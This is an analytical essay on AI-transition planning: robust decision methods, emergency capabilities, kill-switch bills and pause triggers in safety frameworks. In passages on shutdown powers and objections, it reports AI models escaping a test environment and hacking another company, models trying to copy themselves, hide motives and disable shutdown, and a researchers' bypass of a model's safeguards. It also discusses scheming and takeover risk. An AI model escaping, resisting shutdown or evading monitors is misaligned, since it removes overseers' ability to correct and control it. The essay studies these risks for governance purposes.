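The mixed plan beats the company lead when the chance that alignment is hard is above 24%, and it beats the treaty halt until that chance reaches about 82%. So an adviser who puts the chance at 30% and one who puts it at 80% should both recommend the mixed plan, even though they disagree about alignment. Finding a plan that both can recommend is the most useful thing the method can do, but it works only when a plan like the mixed one exists.

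If the chance of cooperation is 10%, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for something like its own deal, the mixed plan beats the company lead only when the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 39%, and the treaty halt is never the best choice.

The mixed plan looks good partly because its invented scores are never far below the best. A real mixture could be worse than either pure plan, for instance if the company slows down enough to lose its lead but not enough to persuade a rival to sign. Even if the mixed plan's score with hard alignment and cooperation were 26 instead of 55, it would still have the lowest maximum regret. But at even odds of cooperation, it would beat the company lead on average only if the chance that alignment is hard were above 39%, instead of 24%.

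The table also leaves out the effect a plan can have on cooperation. A country that works wholeheartedly for a treaty probably makes one more likely. Suppose alignment is as likely to be hard as easy, and the treaty halt raises the chance of cooperation to 80%, while the mixed plan leaves it at 50%. The treaty halt then averages 56.5 and the mixed plan 53. A table like this one suits uncertainties that the planner can't influence, but it can be misleading for others.

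### Routes and margins of error

A plan's score in a given future doesn't show what people could do partway through. Haasnoot and colleagues addressed this in 2013 with Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method planners have used for flood protection. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal. For example, a dike of a certain height works until the sea rises past a certain level. They then draw a diagram like a metro map, showing which other measures people could still switch to at each of these points.

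The map for the three AI plans would be lopsided. A country that starts with a treaty halt can later leave it and back its companies, though it will have lost some of its lead. A country that starts with the company lead can switch to a halt only until a company has automated its own research or rivals have hidden enough chips. If two plans have similar scores, this is a reason to start with the one that leaves more routes open, although it is hard to decide which observation should make people switch.

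Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan misses its target. A plan's robustness is the largest distance from the estimate within which the plan still meets its target in every future.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret effort using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would take a little over a decade to become dangerous. If doubling the number of hidden chips halves this time, inspectors could miss up to about 3% of chips before a five-year pause failed, so the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have almost no margin.

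This is a good way to find out how much a plan depends on one number, but it covers only errors near the starting estimate. If inspectors actually found 80% of the chips, the original estimate would have been so far off that comparing margins of one or two points would not have helped.

### Hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad, who are sympathetic to robust satisficing, raise two challenges to it. The first is that it may rely on probabilities that its users say they don't have. A robust plan does acceptably in *more* futures than its rivals, and judging this requires some way of counting futures.

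Counting each future once amounts to treating them all as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta said this about their own early robustness rule, published in 1972. Equal weighting is a problem because the winner can depend on how the futures are divided up. At a pass mark of 60, each of the three plans passes in two of the four futures. If we split the future with hard alignment and cooperation into two, one with a formal treaty and one with an informal understanding, and leave the scores the same, the treaty halt passes in three of the five futures and wins.

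Analysts can instead ask under how many probability estimates a plan does acceptably. But if they give the estimates weights, they can average them into a single probability, which they could have used from the start. For example, if an analyst gives half the weight to an estimate that alignment has a 10% chance of being hard, and half to an estimate of 50%, the average is 30%.

Mogensen and Thorstad's partial answer is that the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, with no single correct figure within it. The weights would then not be the chances that each estimate is true, so averaging the estimates would make no sense. They are unsure how persuasive this is. Proponents of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a correct figure they haven't found. The answer also doesn't work for people who count futures, because exactly one future will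 happen.

The objection matters less if the planner doesn't need to count anything. The two advisers agreed on the mixed plan because both of their estimates lay between 24% and 82%, and neither had to say how much weight the other's estimate deserved. Minimax regret also avoids counting, so splitting a future in two doesn't change its result. However, a single extreme future can decide that result.

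### Why settle for good enough?

The other challenge is that it isn't obvious why someone who wants a robust plan should look for one that is acceptable in many futures rather than the one that is *best* in the most futures. Simon's own reason was that searching takes effort, so people do well to stop at the first acceptable option. RDM compares its plans side by side, so this reason doesn't apply to the final choice.

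Mogensen and Thorstad draw their answer from voting theory, treating each probability estimate as a voter. Choosing the plan that is best under the most estimates is like an election in which each person votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If two slightly different mixes are on the ballot and each gets 30%, the tax wins with 40%. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so most supporters of one mix would also vote for the other. Vote splitting matters for AI plans because anyone can divide a broad strategy into as many versions as they like.

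The argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed. RDM studies usually define it as low regret, which depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the mixed plan is unavailable. The treaty halt then beats the company lead, because its maximum regret is 45 and the company lead's is 60. Now someone proposes an all-out race that would score 80, 95, 0 and 0 in the four futures. Its maximum regret is 70, the highest of the three, so nobody would choose it by this rule. But its score of 95 raises the treaty halt's maximum regret to 65, so the president switches to the company lead because of a plan that everyone rejected.

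Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed pass mark suits catastrophic risks better. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that left the planet unfit for life would be a catastrophe even if we learned that it was too late for anyone to stop it. Regret doesn't measure how bad such an outcome is. The mixed plan has zero regret when alignment is hard and nobody cooperates, but it scores only 20. A planner who looked only at regret would have no reason to search for a fourth plan that does better in that future. It makes sense to report both scores and regret, and to treat a future in which every plan fails as the most urgent place to look for new ideas.

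Neither argument is conclusive. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method with no pass mark might be better than approval voting. They also note that nobody can yet check whether RDM leads to better long-term results, because those results are still in the future.

### Who chooses the futures

With only four futures on the list, whoever writes it has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose a critic adds a fifth future in which alignment is easy, but a hostile rival overtakes any country that slows down at all. The company lead scores 70 there, the treaty halt 5 and the mixed plan 8. The maximum regrets become 60 for the company lead, 62 for the mixed plan and 65 for the treaty halt, so the company lead now wins narrowly. People would then argue about whether the fifth future belongs on the list instead of how likely it is.

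RDM reduces this problem by generating thousands of futures and encouraging participants to suggest more, but the software can only vary what somebody put into the model. Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for cases where the planner has never thought of a possibility. Mogensen and Thorstad mention, without endorsing it, the idea that a plan which does well in all the futures people can imagine is also more likely to survive the ones they can't. The idea seems most plausible for general abilities, such as being able to stop a training run, and least plausible for a plan tuned to the scores in a table.

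The climate researchers could also throw out any future whose model failed to reproduce 50 years of economic history. AI planners can't test models of a superintelligence or a treaty to halt AI this way, because neither has ever existed.

### What people have tried for AI

No one seems to have published an RDM study that uses a computer to test a transition plan against many futures and find where it fails. There is plenty of related work, mostly written scenarios and crisis exercises.

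The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how few developers control it. In the first scenario, progress has stalled by 2027 and a leading company bets on one enormous training run, whose result determines which of two futures follows. In one ending the result disappoints, and modest, useful AI spreads through society. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and within months people have removed its safeguards and are using copies for automated hacking. A government that had relaxed when progress stalled would be fine in the first ending but unprepared for the second.

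RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Participants in the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of possibilities, including AGI within five years.

In the RAND report closest to this subject, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive and found them too unreliable to plan around. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare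 for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

They then sort policies into two groups. Some are worth having whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Others depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is not. Governments can use this distinction immediately, but it only addresses uncertainty about timing. A policy that makes sense whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050 could still be poor if alignment is hard. Better testing would improve all three plans in the invented table, so it doesn't help a president choose among them.

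Sarma and colleagues also warn against pushing precaution too far, because people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any spending. Minimax regret has the same problem. If extinction scored minus a million, a planner would choose whichever plan did best in the worst futures and ignore everything else. Sarma and colleagues' report synthesizes existing literature; language models drafted most of it and the researchers checked it. It also leaves out a long stagnation in AI, which is Özcan and colleagues' first scenario, and this omission shows how much the analysis depends on who lists the futures.

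RAND also runs exercises. Rich Girven reports 52 sessions, each based on one of nine AGI crises, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 officials and experts faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident. These exercises can reveal that an agency has no authority to act, or that two departments each expect the other to lead. Running ten sessions on the same crisis provides much less evidence about how a plan would do in a different crisis.

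Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) has an aim close to that of RDM. They argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as it can, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slowing it. An RDM study would be a natural way to test whether their measures avoid disaster and keep options open.

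Some work simulates AI policy in a broader sense, such as *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), and *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* announced a sandbox for trying out policies. Applying RDM itself to AI governance remains a proposal. In 2026 one advocate called for free software that would generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own strategies. The advocate knew of nobody already doing this.

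The same advocate saw several problems. Think tanks might not have time to use it. Governments and companies would keep the most important warning signs secret, perhaps until it was too late to prepare. And if every think tank tested its plans on the same model, they would all miss whatever the model left out, which would undercut a benefit of having many groups with different plans, that they make different mistakes.

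A first model could be small. It could take the pause in *AI 2040* and vary three things: the share of chips that inspectors find, how long the treaty lasts, and how fast algorithms improve in the meantime. Ten values for each would give 1,000 futures, which a laptop could simulate in seconds. The chip estimates are already public. The rate of algorithmic improvement would be hard to estimate, since nobody has observed AI research during a pause.

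## Capabilities kept ready for an emergency

Most of the plans described so far rely at some point on people being able to stop a training run, a company's model or the whole industry. That takes legal powers, trained staff and a way to check that it has stopped. Nobody can assemble these during a crisis, so somebody has to build them beforehand and keep them ready.

A reserve can look fine on paper and still be useless. The couple who booked a village hall in case of rain would want to be sure of five things:

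- The hall exists, and they have actually booked it.
- Somebody with the authority to open it will be there on the day.
- They can get it ready in time, given that they will only decide the day before.
- Somebody has tried it out and knows that the ovens work.
- The storm that ruins the garden won't also ruin the hall.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applies much the same standard to banks and other regulated firms that rely on AI. He argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". His main example is human oversight, which firms often list as their fallback for an AI failure. It works only if they keep staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay good at it.

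Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed call centre in case the assistant breaks. If the assistant does well for two years, the bank will be tempted to shrink the call centre. The fallback could then disappear without any change to the written plan. Emergency stockpiles can run down for the same reason.

A government can rehearse parts of its response to losing control of an AI system, such as who signs the order and how long a company takes to cut off access. It can't rehearse the whole event the way a bank can rehearse an outage on a quiet Sunday, because that would mean losing control of a real system.

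### Working out what a government would need

Governments often estimate how likely each possible disaster is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for those that rank highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and think it is poorly suited to AI. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider extremely unlikely, so it can miss the novel risks that advanced AI poses.

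Their alternative, which defence planners already use, starts from what a government would need to be able to do. For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency make the cloud company shut the model down.

The method has four steps:

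1. Write a varied set of scenarios. The team chose four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each type they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI had begun to improve itself. This guards against lopsided lists, such as an American set of 15 planning scenarios in which 12 were about terrorism.
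2. List the capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The full list has 65.
3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much it helps and how much harm it does to others.
4. Choose a rule for what counts as worth having, and see which capabilities pass it in the most scenarios.

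The team compared five rules:

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | passes the load-bearing rule where human existence is at stake |

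Coordination helps in nearly all cases but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which getting institutions moving passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

These results are a demonstration, as the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and says it considers the ranking tentative. Weighting all scenarios equally brings back the problem of counting futures, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can identify which capabilities to keep in reserve, but the team leaves open when a government should use them.

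If the team's findings hold up, governments can't improvise most of what they would need in an emergency. The team thought all but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. The shortfall was largest for loss of control, affecting 62% of the pairings of a capability with a scenario, and smallest for cyber attacks, at 36%, because existing institutions can already handle part of those.

The other finding is that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that had finished 11 might therefore still fail. As with the eight conditions in Google's plan, the probabilities multiply, so if each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 28%. Real responses probably depend less on every capability working, since partial containment can give responders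 more time, which a yes-or-no rating can't show.

The recommendations that would take the fewest resources are to choose a lead agency for each type of crisis now, and to check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it could call on. This is harder than it sounds, given the confusion over leadership that RAND's exercises can expose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new group in the US House of Representatives, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, intends to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, assessing the causes and informing Congress's response. A caucus can't give companies orders, so it could support a lead agency but not replace one.

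The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, recommends checking where an AI system is used, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, and giving it no more access than its task requires, before anything goes wrong. These limits make an emergency less likely. They also make one easier to manage, because responders have less access to cut off.

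The playbook sorts loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. People can still contain "bounded" loss of control, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Emergency reserves matter most in bounded cases, because ordinary procedures can deal with a deviation and nobody recovers from strict loss of control.

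Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead to AI systems being given more and more access, until a malfunction or a misaligned goal would be enough to cause a loss of control. They think society would then have to keep this danger suspended indefinitely, partly through "easy-to-enact emergency response plans". "Easy to enact" is close to the requirement that a reserve work in time. Shelby's problem is also severe for an indefinite reserve, because every quiet year is another reason to cut its budget.

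### Halting, checking and slowing down

Barnett and Scher's Off Switch is the largest of the proposed emergency capabilities. Its technical, legal and institutional parts depend on one another. Even if inspectors know where the chips are, governments need a law that lets someone order them switched off. Governments also need trained inspectors to catch a company that falsely claims to have stopped.

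Mengesha and colleagues' results give some support to the technical part. The only additional capabilities that extinction-level scenarios required, compared with merely catastrophic ones, were for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Preparing for the worst cases therefore adds few capabilities, though they may be expensive.

Barnett and Scher recommend the Off Switch even to people who don't want a halt today, but building it requires much of what a halt would require, including inspections and a record of where chips are. A government that fears a halt may see the switch as the first stage of one and refuse to help build it. The switch would also have to work in a crisis, when Washington and Beijing might be blaming each other for the accident. A country that could halt only its own companies could act quickly, but its rival might keep going. *AI 2040*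 plans a narrower reserve capability, a means of destroying computing power, for use if a signed deal collapses.

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish capabilities needed only after something has gone wrong, such as containment, from those needed beforehand, such as monitoring and verification. Equipment for verifying a treaty belongs to the second group and is useless until installed, but governments can design and test it before they have a treaty, then install it when they sign one.

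The AI Futures Project estimates that a crash programme could get transparent data centres working in 6 to 18 months, which suggests how much time preparing in advance might save. Suppose two governments sign a deal a year before a company would otherwise automate its research. If they only start building the equipment then, they will have it for at most six months of that year, and perhaps for none of it. Both sides must also trust the devices. Beijing would probably suspect equipment that American engineers had designed alone, so some of the cooperation would have to come before the treaty.

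Companies can also slow down without stopping. In July 2026 a letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A company with a lead can slow down by giving up some of it, but a company without one needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea.

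Each of these companies can already slow its own research by giving it less computing power, but none has authority over the others or a reliable way to see how fast their research is moving. Holding research to half speed requires measuring its speed, so a useful early step would be to make companies report how much of their research AI systems do. Lau and colleagues describe a draft US bill that moves in this direction, with disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

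### Shutdown powers in the United States

In June 2026 the US government improvised a shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using an export control law intended for other purposes. The Commerce Department imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that allowed the model to find security flaws and show how to exploit them (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

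This tool was crude, but it worked. The conditions were the easiest possible, because Anthropic ran the models itself and complied, and the models were not trying to stay switched on.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create a power for use in an emergency. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

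The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps once it decided that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but it could also be an AI system hiding its actions from monitors or interfering with a shutdown. The department could therefore sometimes act before a disaster. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would check.

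The bill handles authority well, since it names who decides, and an appeal would not suspend the order. It is weaker on speed and practice. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if an AI system is copying itself across the internet. Companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability but not rehearse using it. The listed powers apply to running systems, so a company could probably obey an order and keep training its next model.

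The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year, that is about two weeks' revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, so paying the fine could be cheaper than shutting down. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which might deter the company more than the fine would.

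A bigger gap is that the bill may not cover an incident its sponsors cite as a reason for it. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to this incident and to the June shutdown. But the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and one of the models had not been released. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case.

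It arguably would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the models had escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. The bill lets the department revise which companies and systems the law covers, but not the definition of an incident. Congress could easily fix this by including in that definition any test in which the AI system affects computers outside the test.

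Other American proposals divide up the authority differently:

- The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track it, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the request, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Republican representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.
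- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Unlike the Kill Switch Act's list of powers, this clearly extends to development.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This makes the halt the starting point, with no need for anyone to trigger it.
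- In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that sets up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide, with a kill switch among the options it must consider. The Indian Express (2026) notes that he had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches nearly two years earlier.

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. The bills to ban superintelligence were also in committee. On 1 December Lau and colleagues reported that Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without its Republican co-author. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*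 (2026) reports that both parties are interested in kill switches but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

### Objections to a kill switch

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can shut down its own service but can't recall the copies. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says more broadly that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

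This objection is mostly right for models that are already public. Governments could ask cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model, which would limit copies that need a data centre but not models small enough to run on a laptop. This works best for countries that host the data centres. A shutdown power is therefore best used before anyone publishes the weights, and a law could require a safety decision at that point.

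A company that controls access to its model can suspend it without shutting down every data centre. Anthropic, for example, suspended two models for all users in June. The Indian Express reports that AI systems have no single plug to pull because they run in data centres around the world, but this objection is much weaker for models that only their developer runs.

**AI that resists.** Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. An emergency capability that relies on the AI's cooperation would fail if the AI resisted. The main reply is that people should use the switch early, when a system first interferes with oversight, and the Kill Switch Act counts such interference as an incident. That only helps if somebody notices the interference, so the emergency capabilities have to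 include monitoring that the AI can't easily fool.

**Services that depend on AI.** Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing access to a model could disrupt workflows overnight. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The department is also to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving users to a backup or earlier version.

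These measures work only if the backup exists. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks works in this field and benefits if the problem looks large, but even half that figure would be worrying.

If hospitals and power companies let their manual procedures lapse, an AI shutdown becomes more harmful each year, and officials will be more reluctant to order one. The government would still have the legal power to do so, but fewer emergencies would justify using it. Requiring critical services to practise working without AI therefore helps keep that power usable.

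Hackers might hijack a kill switch, or a government might use one against a company it dislikes. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, officials would order the company to act rather than control the switch themselves, so hackers who broke into a government computer would still have to get a false order past the company's staff. Officials would also have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, report to Congress and face review in court.

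These checks are fairly weak in the short run. The system stays off during an appeal, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the appeal fails and the company must rely on the court. Keeping the system off is sensible in a real emergency but dangerous if the emergency is fake. Mengesha and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it is based on what a government acting in good faith would do, even though one of its four types of crisis is the concentration of power. A government trying to seize control could use the same containment powers to disable AI systems that its opponents rely on.

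Kennedy's bill avoids this danger by leaving the decision to the companies, but a company would have to cut off its own revenue, perhaps on uncertain evidence and while its competitors kept selling. One compromise would be to let officials order a short suspension immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it beyond a few days.

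## Deciding when to give up the main plan

Emergency powers help only if somebody uses them while they can still work. That person will probably have to act before anyone is sure that the main plan has failed, because certainty may come too late. Two short calculations help determine how early a trigger has to come and how strong the evidence for switching has to be.

### How early to switch

The couple with the garden party check the forecast at noon the day before, because moving the tables and phoning the guests takes an afternoon. If they waited for the first drops of rain, the hall would be no use to them. In general:

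latest time to switch = last moment the fallback can work − (time to notice + time to decide + time to prepare)

Nobody knows the date on which AI will become dangerous, so it is easier to set the trigger at a level of capability. If a capability doubles every d months, and noticing, deciding and preparing take T months altogether, then:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(T/d)

Suppose governments need two months to notice a problem, four to decide what to do and six to prepare, and the relevant AI capability doubles every four months. The capability will double three times while they respond, so they should set the trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins when an AI can complete projects that take a skilled person 800 hours, governments should start switching plans when it can complete projects that take 100 hours.

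| Time needed to respond | Trigger level if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger level if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% of the dangerous level | 71% |
| 6 months | 35% | 13% |
| 12 months | 13% | 1.6% |

Governments that had already done their six months of preparation could wait until 35% of the dangerous level instead of 13%. Being able to wait for better evidence is a good reason to pay for a reserve.

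The formula sets the trigger too high if progress speeds up during the response. If the doubling time is four months for the first half of the year and two months for the second half, the capability doubles four and a half times, and the trigger should be at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level. If tests also miss half of what a model can do, the trigger has to be half that level. But a trigger this low goes off when there is still little evidence that the main plan will fail.

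### How sure to be

Let p be the chance that the main plan will fail, C the cost of switching, and A the loss that switching averts if the plan would have failed. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × A, so people should switch when:

p > C / A

Suppose switching to a fallback loses 5 points on a 100-point scale but prevents a 50-point loss if the main plan would have failed. Planners should then switch once the chance of failure exceeds 10%.

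This threshold is higher when the fallback is poor and lower when switching loses little. If the fallback recovers only 25 of the 50 points, people should wait until the chance of failure is 20%. A short pause that loses half a point and gives people time to avert the whole loss is worthwhile at a 1% chance of failure. So a company should pause on fairly weak evidence and demand much more before abandoning its strategy.

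Most justified switches will look like mistakes, because colleagues will usually be able to say, truthfully, that the main plan would have worked. Suppose the main plan has a 3% chance of failing, and a warning sign appears 80% of the time if the plan is failing and 10% of the time if it is not. When the sign appears, the chance of failure rises to about 20%. That is double the threshold for switching, even though the plan would still have worked about four times out of five.

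Waiting for more evidence can still make sense, but only until the latest time to switch. After that, asking for another study amounts to choosing the main plan.

### The thresholds in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks contain the best-known written triggers in AI. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the top threshold, "Critical", so that it could work out further safeguards.

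This does badly on timing because the pause comes at the dangerous level rather than some way below it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. Eleven days later many Astra workloads were still paused because the company had not finished moving them to environments that met its new security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the engineering work as substantial and very costly.

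A late trigger is less of a problem for a company that can stop its own training quickly, as long as it stops before the model does any harm. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were not Astra, and they attacked before the company had applied its Critical threshold to anything.

The framework's approach to evidence is better. OpenAI paused Astra work on preliminary signs that the model "may" meet the threshold, without waiting for proof. A company should act on such signs when pausing would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

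Even with both calculations, a company can't use capability thresholds to judge when adding safeguards to ever stronger models has stopped working as a strategy. Anthropic's policy once came closer to addressing this, with a commitment to pause training if capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February, which raises the separate question of whether such promises are binding.

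### The Plan C roadmap

The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* has more detailed rules for when to change course. Its two writers call it a very rough draft. It is meant for a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months when there is no international deal.

The company keeps improving its AI until the systems would be able to manage further AI development if they could be trusted to do it. It then stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy before handing AI development over to them. It saves some of its lead because the AI systems will also need time to work safely after the handoff.

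The case for pausing at this level is that more capable AI does safety research faster, so an earlier pause would use up the lead on slower research. It assumes that people can control the systems below this level at fairly low risk. The writers list several exceptions. The company should consider pausing earlier if:

- its methods of control would stop working before the AI was capable enough for a handoff, though the writers would often accept some of this risk to save time for later;
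- its lead is so large that it can afford to pause more than once;
- rivals in China depend on stolen American models and methods, so slowing down costs little because they would slow down too.

It should consider going further before the handoff if:

- stronger AI would speed up safety research, and people could still check the results;
- it has a reliable way to stop stronger systems from secretly working against their overseers, but has not finished preparing for the handoff;
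- it needs stronger AI for a different way out;
- its position is desperate, for instance because the company's leaders are pressing ahead whatever the safety team does.

With this many exceptions, a company that wanted to continue could probably find one that applied. A rule to pause except in desperate situations does little to restrain people who feel desperate most of the time.

The trigger is also hard to see. One of the writers is 80% confident that, by the time a handoff was possible, AI would be speeding up the labour of AI research by 5 to 100 times. A company watching its research speed up could therefore put the pause at almost any point. Mistakes could also have serious consequences. If AI made research progress 20 times faster, a month spent noticing and deciding would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old pace.

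The writers expect real companies to run past the right level, then keep people nominally in charge after those people have become too slow to follow events. They recommend measuring the thresholds and watching carefully for them. Their roadmap also marks an earlier point, when AI triples the speed of research labour. A company could agree then on who will call the pause and what tests will decide it.

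The writers say that a company should pause for longer if it sees more signs that the AI is scheming, and for less time if its competitors are closer. They don't give a probability of AI takeover above which it should give up the plan. They also say that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. If the threshold were 10%, or even 50%, a company that believed this should already have given the plan up. The writers still recommend it because they think the alternatives are mostly worse or out of reach.

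One alternative is to stop improving its AI and let competitors overtake it, which the writers call "self immolation". The company could put everything into safety research, offer the results to whoever takes the lead, and show governments that it was worried enough to sacrifice its position. Whether this is wise depends on how governments respond. Suppose the careful company has a 55% chance of catastrophe if it stays in front, and its less careful rival has an 80% chance. Suppose also that the sacrifice might persuade governments to impose a slowdown, which would cut the chance to 20%. If g is the probability that it persuades them, stepping aside is better when:

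0.8 − 0.6 × g < 0.55, so g > 42%

That is a lot to expect from a gesture, although useful safety research would lower the figure. The writers doubt that rivals would use the research, but warn that a company would find this argument convenient. They think stepping aside may look clearly right in hindsight, but expect chief executives to refuse.

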